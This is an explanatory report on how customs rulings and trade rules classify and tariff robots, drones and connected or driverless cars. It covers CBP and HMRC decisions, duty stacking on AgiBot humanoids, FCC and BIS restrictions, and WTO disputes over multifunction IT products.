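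In ruling NY N356154, *The tariff classification of robotic platforms from China* (December 10, 2025), U.S. Customs and Border Protection considered heading 9023 on its own initiative and rejected it. The buyer's plans didn't matter, because the heading depends on what the product is designed for. Faraday Future had acknowledged that AgiBot did not design the robots solely for demonstration. The A2 can grasp and deliver objects, and the D1 Ultra can carry loads on inspection or emergency work. Even the D1 Edu, which comes with teaching tools, did not qualify, because it also suits research and entertainment. The agency classified all four robots under 8479.89.9599, whose description ends in "Other: Other: Other".

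### What makes a robot industrial

Heading 8479 has a subheading for "industrial robots", 8479.50. On September 18, 2023, CBP ruled on two Hyundai robots, classifying one under that subheading and the other outside it.

The S1 is a robot that carries food to restaurant tables. Staff push it around the room once so that it can map the tables. After that it drives itself, but people load and unload its trays. In *The tariff classification of a serving robot from South Korea* (2023), ruling NY N335128, U.S. Customs and Border Protection noted that the S1 works only in food service and "is not reprogrammable for other uses", and classified it under the residual line, 8479.89.

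The B1 is a flat, self-driving platform that comes with open-source software and no preset task. Developers program it for factories, warehouses or laboratories. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The tariff classification of mobile robot from South Korea* (2023), ruling NY N335129, classified it under "industrial robots". The B1 and the restaurant robot both navigate with laser sensors and a 3D camera, and neither has an arm. But only the B1 lets users give it new jobs, and it is meant for factories or warehouses rather than restaurants. The B1 letter gives no reasons, so it is hard to tell which difference decided the classification. Both codes carried a 2.5 percent duty, so Hyundai paid the same either way.

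A later ruling used a stricter test. The MBR-6, a 2,300-kilogram machine with two robotic arms, unloads up to 2,000 cartons an hour from shipping containers. Its importer proposed 8428.70, the line for industrial robots within the heading for lifting and loading machinery. U.S. Customs and Border Protection disagreed in *The tariff classification of an unloading robot system from South Korea* (ruling NY N350122, July 1, 2025). It said the robot does not do "intensive production tasks in a structured environment" and is closer to a service robot, and classified it under 8428.90, the line for other machinery in the same heading.

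These decisions are hard to reconcile. The S1 letter cites the World Customs Organization's Explanatory Notes, which list loading and unloading among the typical tasks of industrial robots. The agency treated an armless platform as an industrial robot but not the two-armed MBR-6, whose whole job is unloading. AgiBot's D1 Ultra seems to fit 8479.50 as well as the B1 does, since users can program it, mount equipment on it and send it into industrial sites. The AgiBot ruling does not mention 8479.50, although it lists the same specialist as the Hyundai letters. Perhaps the agency's idea of an industrial robot had narrowed by then.

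### Robots with a named job

A robot avoids most of these problems if the tariff already names what it does. Dyson's Spot+Scrub Ai navigates with lasers and a camera, vacuums and mops, and washes its own pads at a docking station. Dyson proposed heading 8509, for household appliances. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The tariff classification of a robot vacuum cleaner* (2026), ruling NY N356793 of January 5, 2026, placed it in 8508.11 with ordinary vacuum cleaners because heading 8509 excludes vacuum cleaners.

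PYBOT is a small classroom robot with an expressive face, which children program in Python to follow lines and solve mazes. The importer called it a toy, but classification under heading 9503, which covers toys, depends on principal use. In *The tariff classification of a learning robot from Korea* (ruling NY N349256, June 17, 2025), U.S. Customs and Border Protection found that any fun serves the learning, much as it had found for RoboThespian. It classified PYBOT under a line in heading 8543 for portable electronic education devices "primarily designed for children".

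Samsung's Ballie, a rolling ball that answers questions with a language model, controls household appliances and projects video on walls, has no such line. U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) put it in the residual part of heading 8543, for electrical machines, in *The tariff classification of a personal assistant robot from Vietnam* (ruling NY N350114, July 3, 2025). CBP noted that its wheels are its only mechanical feature. Pepper also rolls around and talks to people, but it gestures too, and it is in the residual heading for mechanical appliances.

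| Ruling | Robot | Can users program it for new tasks? | Code | Ordinary duty at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HQ H050116 (2009) | RoboThespian | Not stated | 9023.00 | Free |
| HQ H301814 (2020) | Pepper | Yes | 8479.89 | 2.8% |
| NY N335128 (2023) | Hyundai S1 | No | 8479.89 | 2.5% |
| NY N335129 (2023) | Hyundai B1 | Yes | 8479.50 | 2.5% |
| NY N349256 (2025) | PYBOT | Yes | 8543.70 | Free |
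| NY N350122 (2025) | MBR-6 | Not stated | 8428.90 | Free |
| NY N350114 (2025) | Ballie | Not stated | 8543.70 | 2.6% |
| NY N356154 (2025) | AgiBot (four models) | Yes | 8479.89 | 2.5% |
| NY N356793 (2026) | Dyson Spot+Scrub Ai | Not stated | 8508.11 | Free |

### Why open programming leads to the residual heading

Heading 9023 excludes anything with a second use, so every application that an owner can add counts against classifying the robot as a teaching model. The specific-function note excludes a robot that moves and gestures from the computer heading, even though its openness to new programs should count in its favor there. No heading names "a machine that does what its owner programs it to do", so a general-purpose robot goes into 8479.89 by default.

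A narrow heading can be worded to prevent this. PYBOT is also programmable, but its line depends only on what the device is "primarily" for, so a child's side projects don't affect its classification. Programmability even seems to help a device qualify for the industrial robot line, as the B1 shows. A device can also end up in the residual heading for reasons other than openness. The S1 did because no heading names the one job it does.

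### How an aluminium tariff reached a humanoid

The ordinary duty on the AgiBot robots was only 2.5 percent, but on December 10, 2025, U.S. Customs and Border Protection listed four further duties that applied to them. These were 10 percent on all Chinese goods, a 10 percent "reciprocal" tariff, the 25 percent Section 301 duty, and 50 percent on the value of the aluminium in each robot.

Take a humanoid priced at $30,000 that contains $3,000 of aluminium. Both figures are illustrative.

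| Duty | Charged on | Rate | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary duty | $30,000 | 2.5% | $750 |
| Additional duty on Chinese goods | $30,000 | 10% | $3,000 |
| Reciprocal tariff | $27,000 | 10% | $2,700 |
| Section 301 duty | $30,000 | 25% | $7,500 |
| Aluminium duty | $3,000 | 50% | $1,500 |
| Total | | | $15,450 |

The total is 51.5 percent of the price. The third line assumes that the reciprocal tariff did not apply to the aluminium. The ruling gives that exemption only to goods under 9903.85.09, a code for products made with American aluminium, but it assigns the robots to 9903.85.08. This looks like a slip, since the exemption makes sense as a way to avoid charging duty twice on the same metal. A literal reading of the ruling would add $300.

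A February 2025 proclamation extended the aluminium tariff to "derivative" products that contain the metal, which officials listed by tariff code. The tariff applied to the robots because the list included their code, 8479.89.9599, a catch-all for machines that drafters had not named elsewhere. Miller (2025), in *Inclusion requests result in 400+ additions to S232's derivatives list*, reported that the Commerce Department added more than 400 codes to the steel and aluminium lists in August 2025 alone.

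A later proclamation gives two grounds for keeping a product on the list. Either the listing stops importers from evading the metal tariff, or the product itself contributes to the threat to American metal producers. Importers do not bring in humanoid robots to evade the aluminium tariff. An aluminium maker could argue that the robots meet the second ground because a robot built in America might have used American metal, but the same is true of almost anything with a metal frame.

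### What has changed since

Two of the five duties, the 10 percent tariffs, no longer apply. They rested on emergency powers, and the Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs in early 2026, before the law firm Thompson Coburn published *New Proclamation Makes Major Revisions to Section 232 Tariffs* (2026) in April.

Since April 6, 2026, the metals duty has applied to a product's full customs value, whatever its metal content, under the proclamation *Strengthening Actions Taken To Adjust Imports of Aluminum, Steel, and Copper* (Federal Register, 2026). The rate depends on which annex lists the product's code. One annex sets 50 percent, mostly for metal articles themselves. Another sets 25 percent and includes many of the machines added in 2025, according to the trade publication EMSNow. A third raises the combined ordinary and metals duties to 15 percent until the end of 2027; its products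 include metal-forming dies and parts of nuclear reactors (The White House, *Annex III*, 2026). A fourth exempts its products from the steel and aluminium duties.

The possible results for the same $30,000 humanoid differ widely, assuming the ordinary and Section 301 duties are unchanged and no new duties have replaced the emergency ones.

| Treatment of the robot's code | Metals duty | Total duty |
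|---|---|---|
| Removed from the list | $0 | $8,250 |
| 15 percent annex | $3,750 | $12,000 |
| 25 percent annex | $7,500 | $15,750 |
| 50 percent annex | $15,000 | $23,250 |

In the 25 percent annex, the metals duty on the same robot would be five times what it was in December 2025. But according to the National Law Review, a product in the 15 or 25 percent annex owes no metals duty if the covered metal makes up less than 15 percent of its weight. For the 69-kilogram A2 Ultra, the limit is about 10.4 kilograms. A robot just below that limit would owe $7,500 less than one just above it.

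A list of codes also includes goods that contain none of the metals. The proclamation exempts them, and U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Technical Corrections to Section 232 Duties* (2026) gave importers a separate 0 percent code for declaring them.

### Counting robots

American import statistics follow the ten-digit codes. The database Base reproduces U.S. Customs and Border Protection's B1 ruling beside a Census Bureau figure of $66.7 million a month for imports under 8479.50. The Bureau can report that figure because industrial robots have their own line, but after these rulings it includes armless platforms and omits the two-armed unloader.

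Nobody can extract a similar figure for humanoids, because they share 8479.89.9599 with restaurant robots and all other machines the tariff schedule does not name, so estimates come from market analysts. *U.S. bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (Chan, 2026) cites the research firm Omdia, which counted about 15,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in 2025, more than 5,000 each from AgiBot and its Chinese rival Unitree. The tariff data cannot show how many of them reached the United States.

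China's 2026 tariff adds a code for "intelligent bionic robots", with a zero import duty, and two for cleaning robots, according to Pandaily's *China Adds Multiple New Robot Tariff Codes in 2026 Tariff Adjustment* (2025). If exporters use the first code for humanoids, Chinese export records may soon measure America's humanoid imports better than American records do.

### The national security investigation

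The United States is meanwhile considering a tariff on robots as a category. The Commerce Department opened a Section 232 investigation into robotics and industrial machinery on September 2, 2025, according to the policy tracker PRIA's *Robots Invading?*. The investigation defined its subject by type of equipment, and most of what it covered is ordinary factory machinery. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *特朗普认定进口威胁国家安全，却暂缓加税，为制造业成本留出缓冲* (2026) lists industrial robots, computer-controlled machining centres, lathes and milling machines, presses, welding and workpiece-handling machines, industrial furnaces, and laser and water-jet cutters.

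In the White House proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Robotics, Industrial Machinery, and Their Parts and Components* (October 28, 2026), President Trump accepted the department's finding that these imports threaten national security. By then the concern extended beyond factory equipment. Taiwan's 商傳媒 reports in *美國評估進口機器人威脅國安 川普暫不課關稅尋求協商* (2026) that the government singled out humanoids, four-legged robots and autonomous ground vehicles as directly supporting the American military.

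The proclamation orders officials to negotiate with trading partners and report within 180 days, but it sets no new duty (EconoTimes, *Trump Directs Trade Talks on Robotics Imports, Leaves Tariffs Open*, 2026). Tariffs remain possible if the talks disappoint. The 180 days end on April 26, 2027, and no tariff had been imposed by mid-November, according to Sun's *Who Builds the Machines That Build the Machines?* (2026).

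If a tariff comes and relies on customs codes alone, it could miss its targets, as the rulings above show. A duty on 8479.50 would cover the B1 but none of AgiBot's humanoids or robot dogs. It would also miss an Austrian gantry robot for loading workpieces, even though the investigation covered machines that handle workpieces. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The tariff classification of a portal robot handling unit from Austria* (2026), ruling NY N359798 of April 7, 2026, put that robot under 8428.90. Adding that code to the tariff would also cover hospital patient lifts. Adding 8479.89 would bring in the humanoids, along with every other machine the tariff schedule doesn't name.

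Parts would be harder still. A former robotics executive quoted by 商傳媒 considers components such as sensors, actuators and precision gears the most worrying gap in American supply. Many of these have their own headings, which also cover parts for washing machines and cars. Robot-specific parts can be classified under odd headings too. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The tariff classification of a parts kit from China*, ruling NY N362150 of June 26, 2026, puts a kit for Amazon's Hercules warehouse robot under 8431.20, with parts for forklifts.

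The American communications regulator defined the robots it restricts without using tariff codes. On July 28, 2026, the FCC (2026) barred new foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" from the authorisation that most electronics need before import. Models already authorised may still enter, and the Department of War can approve exceptions. The law firm Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters* describes the definition as covering mobile machines, including humanoids and quadrupeds, that meet several criteria, the first concerning locomotion, navigation and obstacle avoidance. A new AgiBot humanoid is therefore barred whichever heading CBP chooses for it.

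A definition based on what a robot does can be too broad. The first criterion alone would cover Dyson's vacuum cleaner. The FCC exempted stationary robots, industrial arms and anything under 4.4 pounds, according to Humanoid.guide's *FCC humanoid robot ban blocks future foreign made models*, so a heavier household robot is excluded only if it fails one of the other criteria.

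## How are drones and driverless vehicles classified?

U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) classified one small photography drone as a helicopter in 2009 and another as a digital camera in 2015. Since 2022 drones have had their own heading, 8806, which settled that question. The heading raises a new one, though, because it separates drones that fly only under remote control from drones that can do more, and a manufacturer can change what a drone does with new software. The tariff makes no such distinction for cars. American officials seeking to restrict foreign drones and foreign driverless cars have mostly written their own definitions.

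### From helicopter to camera and back

The Draganflyer X4 has four rotors and a camera mount, and weighs 680 grams. In *The tariff classification of a remotely operated, unmanned helicopter from Canada* (ruling NY N085658, December 18, 2009), CBP classified it under 8802.11.0030, which covers new helicopters weighing up to 998 kilograms. CBP gave no reasons in the letter, but the Explanatory Notes of the time placed radio-guided aircraft in heading 8802. Import statistics would have counted the X4 on the same line as helicopters that carry people.

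Six years later the shopping channel HSN asked about a quadcopter with a built-in high-definition camera. CBP's *The tariff classification of an HD video drone with accessories* (ruling NY N269396, October 29, 2015) treats it as a combination of a camera and a remote-controlled copter. CBP thought neither description was more specific, so it turned to essential character. Because the drone's main purpose was to record images, CBP decided that this character came from the camera and classified the whole drone with digital cameras under 8525.80.4000.

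The Draganflyer was also marketed for photography. The visible difference is that it came with a camera mount, while HSN's drone had a built-in camera. The 2015 letter does not discuss heading 8802, so it is hard to know whether the officer considered classifying the drone as an aircraft.

CBP took more than seven years to answer a third request. On November 14, 2014, 3D Robotics asked about three multicopters and a styrofoam plane, which it considered recreational models that should be classified with toys. They could take off and land automatically, follow a person and return to their launch point. CBP's ruling of January 11, 2022, HQ H260564, *Internal Advice request regarding the tariff classification of certain models* (2022), classified them as aircraft of heading 8802, partly because the company's website had described its drones as tools for mapping and surveying. Sixteen days later,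 a new edition of the American tariff schedule took effect and moved drones out of heading 8802.

| Date | Drone | Classified as | Code | Ordinary duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2009 | Draganflyer X4 | Helicopter | 8802.11 | Free |
| October 2015 | HSN video drone | Digital camera | 8525.80 | Free |
| January 2022 | 3D Robotics multicopters | Helicopter | 8802.11 | Free |
| January 2022 | 3D Robotics Aero | Airplane | 8802.20 | Free |

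The ordinary duty on the drones was zero every time, so most importers had little reason to care how they were classified. But the classification did affect the duty on accessories. HSN wanted its spare battery kit classified as a toy accessory. CBP refused because the drone was not a toy, and classified the kit as lithium-ion batteries, with a duty of 3.4 percent.

The code mattered more for Chinese drones, because Section 301 duties depend on it. When heading 8806 was introduced, the United States kept drones free of ordinary duty and kept the 25 percent duty on those from China, according to *New Import Codes for Drones*, a note from the law firm Wiley Rein. Flight rules did not depend on the import code. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) defines a small unmanned aircraft as one weighing less than 55 pounds at take-off, and CBP cited that definition to support its answer to 3D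 Robotics.

### How heading 8806 is divided

The legal notes, reproduced in English in the Japan Tariff Association's *Aircraft, spacecraft, and parts thereof*, define an unmanned aircraft as one designed to fly without a pilot on board. It may have a permanently built-in camera, so the reasoning of the 2015 ruling no longer applies. The definition excludes flying toys "designed solely for amusement purposes", which stay in heading 9503.

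Drones that carry passengers have their own subheading, 8806.10. The rest are classified by weight and by whether they are "for remote-controlled flight only", as in the U.S. Census Bureau's export list, *Schedule B*.

| Maximum take-off weight | Remote-controlled flight only | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 250 g | 8806.21 | 8806.91 |
| Over 250 g, up to 7 kg | 8806.22 | 8806.92 |
| Over 7 kg, up to 25 kg | 8806.23 | 8806.93 |
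| Over 25 kg, up to 150 kg | 8806.24 | 8806.94 |
| Over 150 kg | 8806.29 | 8806.99 |

The notes define take-off weight as the most the machine can weigh in normal flying order, including payload, equipment and fuel, but they do not define "for remote-controlled flight only". The Explanatory Notes help a little. Their French text, in the Swiss Federal Customs Administration's *Navigation aérienne ou spatiale* (2022), contrasts flight that an operator elsewhere controls at every moment with flight programmed to run without an operator. It also lists functions a drone may have, including satellite positioning for returning to the take-off point, obstacle avoidance, and object recognition and tracking, but it doesn't explain which kind of flight those functions count as.

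Most camera drones fall between the two descriptions. A person flies them nearly all the time, but they can return on their own if the signal drops. Subheadings 8806.21 to 8806.29 exclude most good camera drones if "only" means that the drone can never fly without an operator, but include nearly all of them if it means that a person normally flies the drone.

### Two British answers in one week

HMRC, the British tax and customs authority, issued rulings on both sides of this line in December 2025. All of them covered folding quadcopters for hobbyists, with a camera and a maximum take-off weight under 249 grams. The descriptions are so similar, and the ruling numbers so close together, that one importer may well have requested all the rulings.

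On December 2, HMRC's *Information for ruling 600014489* (2025) placed a drone in subheading 8806.91, part of the "other" group. Rulings 600014490 and 600014491 used the same subheading that day. On December 5, HMRC's *Information for ruling 600014485* (2025) placed another drone in 8806.21, the subheading for remote-controlled flight only. Rulings 600014477, 600014479, 600014483 and 600014484 also used 8806.21.

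| Function in HMRC's description | Five drones in 8806.21 | Three drones in 8806.91 |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude hold | All | All |
| Optical flow stabilisation | Three | All |
| Tap Fly, in the phone app | All | None |
| GPS and GLONASS positioning | None | All |
| Return to home | None | All |
| Waypoint flight and follow-me | None | All |
| Failsafe landing | None | All |

Altitude hold keeps the drone at a set height, and optical flow uses a downward camera to stop it drifting. Both features appear in both columns, so neither can have decided the classification. In ruling 600014479, HMRC recorded that the stabilisation "operates automatically" but still chose 8806.21. Tap Fly, in which the pilot normally taps a point on the screen and the drone flies towards it, did not take a drone out of the category for remote-controlled flight only either.

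HMRC said that the return-to-home function gave the three drones in 8806.91 their essential character. In the rulings, satellite positioning, waypoints, follow-me and failsafe landing appear only on drones that also have return to home, so the rulings don't show whether any of those functions would be enough alone. A drone that follows its owner but can't fly home would be a useful test.

The result seems defensible, but HMRC's reasoning is odd. It applied Rule 3(b), the essential character test, which compares components, but return to home is a function, and the two groups of subheadings do not describe different components. HMRC could have argued more simply that a drone able to fly home without its pilot is not "for remote-controlled flight only". In ruling 600014489, HMRC also described the functions as "embedded functions rather than user-selectable flight modes". This does not seem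 to be a test, because HMRC reached the same code in the other two rulings without using the phrase.

### Other countries, same functions

The Swiss Federal Customs Administration's *Luft- oder Raumfahrzeuge* (2024) takes the opposite approach. It uses code 8806.22, for remote-controlled flight only, for a 1,388-gram drone that returns to its starting point by satellite, avoids obstacles with computer vision and tracks objects automatically. The file number suggests that the decision dates from 2018, before the heading existed, so officials may have converted the old code without closely checking the new wording.

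In the Mauritius Revenue Authority's *Classification of Drones*, a GPS drone with active tracking also went under 8806.22. The same document puts a small quadcopter without a camera or GPS in the toy heading, although it has a "One Key Return" button. That button is a more basic version of the return-to-home function that was enough in Britain to take a drone out of the remote-controlled group.

CBP has not settled the point for the United States. DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the consumer drone market, imported its Mini 2 and Mini 3 Pro under 8806.21 in September 2022. Both weigh 249 grams and can return home on their own, track a subject and fly a preset route. On HMRC's reasoning, they belong in 8806.91. CBP accepted DJI's code without discussion in *Application for Further Review of Protest No. 2720-24-105155* (HQ H339851, December 8, 2025) because the dispute was about where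 the drones came from.

A rule for autonomous drones based on the 8806.9 codes would therefore cover British hobby drones but miss the same sort of drone entering America. It would also cover some real weapons. *The tariff classification of a Geranium-2 Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) from Russia* (CBP ruling NY N352096, August 27, 2025) deals with the Russian version of the Shahed 136 attack drone, which an American company wanted to import, jammed or captured, for study. CBP classified it under 8806.99, with a 35 percent duty for Russian goods. The tariff distinguishes that drone from the British quadcopters only by weight.

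### What a software update does

Suppose a maker ships 249-gram drones to Britain with a satellite receiver but no return-to-home function, then adds the function in an update a month later. Customs classifies goods by their condition on arrival, so the drones already imported keep their code. The next shipment, with the new software installed at the factory, would probably fall under 8806.91, even though the hardware is the same.

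The importer's ruling would not cover that shipment. Each HMRC ruling describes a particular set of functions but lasts three years, long enough for many updates. American rulings also apply only to the functions they describe.

A manufacturer could also ship the drone without the function and add it through software when the owner first connects a phone. Or it could leave the advanced part of the function in the phone app, where Tap Fly was. HMRC's rulings do not address whether a drone is still "for remote-controlled flight only" if its hardware can do more and only the software is missing. An officer could reasonably refuse the lower group because of the hardware, but the rulings so far are based on the functions listed in the description.

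In the United States, software has already affected a drone's duty by helping determine its country of origin. CBP had charged DJI's Mini drones the 25 percent Section 301 duty, believing they were Chinese. DJI showed that a manufacturer in Malaysia assembled them and made the boards that drive the motors. A few main circuit boards came from China, but CBP reasoned that these became functional only when workers in Malaysia loaded the software. It ruled that the drones were Malaysian and lifted the duty.

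### The drone tariff of 2026

The autonomy line matters less to American importers than it might, because the new drone tariff mostly uses other tests. In August 2026 the White House announced Section 232 duties on drones. GHY's *U.S. Imposes New Section 232 Tariffs on Unmanned Aircraft Systems and Components* (2026), a customs broker's summary, gives the rates:

- 100 percent on drones with a take-off weight above 25 kilograms, drones of any weight with thermal imaging, docking stations, and some components
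- 25 percent on other drones of 25 kilograms or less, and on some other components
- 15 percent for the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Switzerland and Liechtenstein, and 10 percent for the United Kingdom

The requirements start in two stages, on September 3, 2026 and February 9, 2027.

For heavy drones, the White House's *Annex IV* (2026) lists the tariff codes on both sides of the autonomy line (8806.24 and 8806.29, and 8806.94 and 8806.99). An importer therefore can't escape the tariff by arguing about whether a return-to-home function makes a drone autonomous. The 25-kilogram limit also matches a weight band already in the heading, so the code shows whether a drone is over the limit.

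Drones with thermal cameras have no tariff code of their own. The White House's *Annex II* (2026) sets a 25 percent duty on drones under 8806.21, 8806.22 and 8806.23 only if they have no thermal camera. The Mauritian GPS drone, which weighs 1.6 kilograms and records thermal infrared video, would share a code with an ordinary camera drone, but its duty would be four times as high. Thermal cameras are useful to firefighters and roof inspectors as well as armies, so this test is likely to catch a good deal of civilian equipment.

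Other duties still apply on top. Take an illustrative $1,000 drone under 25 kilograms, and assume the Section 301 rate is still 25 percent.

| Drone | Section 232 | Section 301 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made in China, no thermal camera | $250 | $250 | $500 |
| Made in Malaysia, no thermal camera | $250 | $0 | $250 |
| Made in China, thermal camera | $1,000 | $250 | $1,250 |

Docking stations, where drones land and recharge, have no heading of their own. They share codes with power converters (8504.40.9580) and electrical control panels (8537.10.9170), and these codes also cover a lot of unrelated equipment. The White House's *Annex I* (2026) limits both codes to goods "for use in UAS", meaning unmanned aircraft systems. The aluminium tariff, which reached AgiBot's humanoids through a residual code, had no such limit.

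The annex takes a similar approach to parts, but the condition is harder to check. Some codes cover only parts for drones above 25 kilograms, and exclude parts for retail delivery, farming or sale to the Department of War. Two identical parts can therefore be treated differently because one will go into a crop sprayer. A customs officer can't tell this from the part itself and has to rely on the importer's paperwork.

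### The Covered List

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) restricts foreign drones, like foreign robots, by refusing to authorise new models, without using customs codes. Its Covered List names communications equipment that national security officials consider an unacceptable risk.

In December 2024, Congress passed a defence law that gave security agencies a year to review the Chinese drone makers DJI and Autel. If no agency finished the review, their equipment would go on the FCC's list. On December 22, 2025, the FCC went further and added all foreign-made drones and their "critical components".

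The FCC entry defines a drone as an unmanned aircraft and the associated equipment needed to operate it. It therefore treats a Norwegian inspection drone the same as a Chinese one, regardless of weight or autonomy. The critical components include flight controllers, communication and navigation systems, ground stations, sensors and cameras, batteries and motors, along with their software. This list is very broad, but the entry has little direct effect on a motor sold alone, because a bare electric motor generally needs no FCC approval.

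As with robots, the entry does not affect models the FCC had already approved. A buyer in 2026 could still get an older DJI model, but DJI could not get approval for a new model to replace it.

The FCC narrowed the entry within weeks. On January 7, 2026, it exempted, until January 1, 2027, drones and components on the Defense Department's Blue UAS list, which names products the military has vetted. It gave the same temporary exemption to products that count as domestic under the Buy American rules, which currently require manufacture in the United States and more than 65 percent domestic content by cost. The Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security can also clear particular drones or classes of drones.

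Without the second exemption, a drone assembled in Ohio could have fallen under the measure because of its foreign battery and motors, even though the measure was partly meant to build up American production. The exemption fixed this but introduced a 65 percent threshold, which a manufacturer can cross when a supplier changes its prices.

### Connected cars

Driverless vehicles are easier for customs to classify, because their tariff code doesn't depend on whether they drive themselves. Heading 8703 covers passenger cars and divides them largely by engine type and size. A robotaxi has the same code as an otherwise identical car with a human driver, so a rule for driverless cars would have to identify them by something other than their tariff code.

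The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its connected vehicles rule on January 16, 2025. BIS was worried that companies linked to China or Russia could collect data through cars on American roads or take control of the cars remotely. The rule starts by defining a connected vehicle broadly, as one made mainly for public roads that has networked hardware and software on board and can communicate wirelessly with other devices or networks. That definition covers practically every new car, whether or not it drives itself.

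The rule then restricts only two systems inside the car. The first, the vehicle connectivity system, is the hardware and software that directly enables radio communication above 450 megahertz. Its hardware includes cellular modems, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth modules, telematics units and external antennas, but not brackets, diodes and other components that don't help it communicate. The second, an automated driving system, can perform the entire task of driving on a sustained basis, even if only in certain places or conditions. The rule covers only its software.

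Starting with model year 2027, manufacturers may not import or sell cars with covered software from companies tied to China or Russia. The ban on connectivity hardware starts with model year 2030. Firmware, which controls one particular piece of hardware, is exempt, and so is open-source software unless a company has modified it and kept the changes private.

BIS's September 2024 proposal defined connectivity mainly by the 450-megahertz floor. Commenters pointed out that this would cover items that have little to do with sending data to an adversary, such as satellite radio and GPS receivers. BIS agreed that the definition was too broad, and the final rule excludes items that only receive one-way signals. It also excludes items used only for automotive sensing, such as radar and lidar, and ultra-wideband keys that unlock the car.

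The weight limit in the 2025 rule leaves a gap. The proposal had included heavy trucks and buses, but industry commenters objected that those vehicles had different and more complicated supply chains. BIS left out vehicles with a rated weight above 10,000 pounds, without claiming they were safe, and said it would write a separate rule for them. The 2025 rule therefore does not cover a Chinese-built city bus with a modem and cameras, though the bus can record the same streets as a Chinese-built car, and probably more of them.

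The definition of automated driving has the same weakness as the drone heading. It excludes systems that steer and brake while the driver supervises, because the driver still does part of the task. A carmaker could remove the need for supervision with an update, and the definition would then cover the driving software. Since the bans apply when a company imports or sells a car, they would seem to cover new cars with the updated software but not cars already on the road running the same code.

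BIS exempts covered software that existed before March 17, 2026, but the exemption ends if a company tied to China or Russia maintains or alters the code after that date. A carmaker that relies on the exemption has to know who wrote each later update, which inspecting the car at the port would not reveal.

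## What happens when technology outgrows a category?

A drone can gain a function overnight through a software update. Office equipment changed more slowly, but by the early 2000s many computer screens could also show films and many printers could copy and fax. Governments had promised one another low tariffs on computer products, and they disagreed about whether the wording of those promises still covered a product that did more than the negotiators had in mind. Governments had also limited exports of fast computers, and officials kept raising the limit as ordinary machines reached it.

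### Network equipment, 1995 to 1998

In the Uruguay Round, the talks that created the World Trade Organization (WTO), the European Communities (EC, now the EU) listed its maximum duty for each product in a document called a schedule. The maximums for computers and their parts, under headings 8471 and 8473, were generally lower than those for telecommunications equipment, under heading 8517. The schedule did not mention local area network (LAN) equipment, the cards, hubs, bridges and routers that connect computers in an office. This equipment could plausibly fall into either group, because it is used with computers but carries communications between them.

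The Americans thought they had secured the computer rate, which British and Irish customs had generally applied. Nobody raised the question during the talks. From June 1995, according to the American complaint, customs offices in the EC charged the higher telecommunications rate. The complaint also covered personal computers with multimedia features. Customs offices, particularly in Britain, had moved some of these out of heading 8471, which raised the duty from 3.5 to 14 percent.

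A WTO panel rejected the United States' claim about multimedia computers but sided with it on LAN equipment, according to the trade news service SUNS (1998). The panel couldn't tell from the tariff schedule's wording whether a LAN card was a computer product, so it relied on the "legitimate expectations" of the exporting country, which it inferred mainly from British and Irish practice.

The WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals from WTO panels, overturned that finding in *European Communities* (1998). A tariff promise is part of a treaty, so its meaning depends on the parties' common intention, which one side's expectations can't establish. The evidence was also limited, because the panel had considered practice in only five of the twelve member states. Germany had consistently treated LAN equipment as telecommunications equipment, France had no uniform practice, and a British ruling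 had classified Cisco's routers as telecommunications equipment shortly before the talks ended. The Appellate Body concluded that the EC as a whole had no consistent practice, and that inconsistent practice cannot show what a promise means.

This reasoning is sound as treaty law, but it has the awkward effect of leaving a customs union more freedom to reclassify a product when its offices disagree with one another than when they agree.

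The Appellate Body was also "puzzled" that the panel had ignored the Harmonized System (HS) and its Explanatory Notes, even though both sides had negotiated in HS codes. In April 1997 the World Customs Organization's HS Committee had classified certain LAN equipment as computer equipment. The EC had entered reservations, and it argued that a 1997 decision could not confirm how officials classified the goods in 1993 and 1994. The Appellate Body thought the decision might be relevant, but it did not do the analysis it said the panel had missed. The United States lost because the Appellate Body rejected the panel's reasoning, and the WTO never settled whether the EC had promised the computer rate.

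The panel had also held that the EC, as the importer, should have made the scope of its promise clear. The Appellate Body disagreed, because tariff talks involve give and take and both sides have an interest in precision. Still, the United States gave a believable account of how the gap arose, describing "two groups of busy negotiators" who had hundreds of tariff lines to cover and counted on existing practice to continue.

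The dispute soon lost its practical importance. The Information Technology Agreement (ITA) of 1996 removed participants' tariffs on network equipment, and the 2007 HS put most of it under heading 8517, the heading German customs had favored.

### Monitors, set-top boxes and printers, 2008 to 2010

About 70 WTO members joined the Information Technology Agreement (ITA). Participants classified some products differently, so the drafters identified those products by a description in words and the others by tariff code. The EU's schedule extended the zero duty rate to the described products "wherever the product is classified", so a customs office could move such a product to another heading without bringing back the duty.

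The EU brought back duties anyway on versions of three products that had gained functions. It argued that the extra functions made some of them consumer goods outside the agreement, according to AJOT's trade-press report *EU loses in WTO information technology row*. The report put EU imports of the three products at about $11 billion. The United States, Japan and Taiwan asked for a WTO panel in August 2008.

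| Product | The 1996 promise | What the EU relied on | EU duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat-panel displays | A description: displays "for" products covered by the agreement, such as computers | The screen could also take a picture from a video source | 14% |
| Set-top boxes | A description: devices with a modem for reaching the internet and exchanging information | The box could record, or used a connection that the EU did not count as a modem | Up to 14% |
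| Multifunction printers | A tariff code for computer input and output units | The machine could copy, or fax without a computer | 6% for machines treated as copiers |

The WTO panel in *Tariff Treatment of Certain Information Technology Products* ruled against the EU on all three products on August 16, 2010. It followed the method the Appellate Body had set out in 1998 and started from the wording of the EU's tariff commitment.

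For displays, much of the argument was about the word "for". The EU read it almost as "only for", so it classified a monitor with a digital video socket as a video monitor because it could show a film from a DVD player. The panel read the word more loosely and held that a screen made to work with a computer could still be "for" a computer if it also worked with something else.

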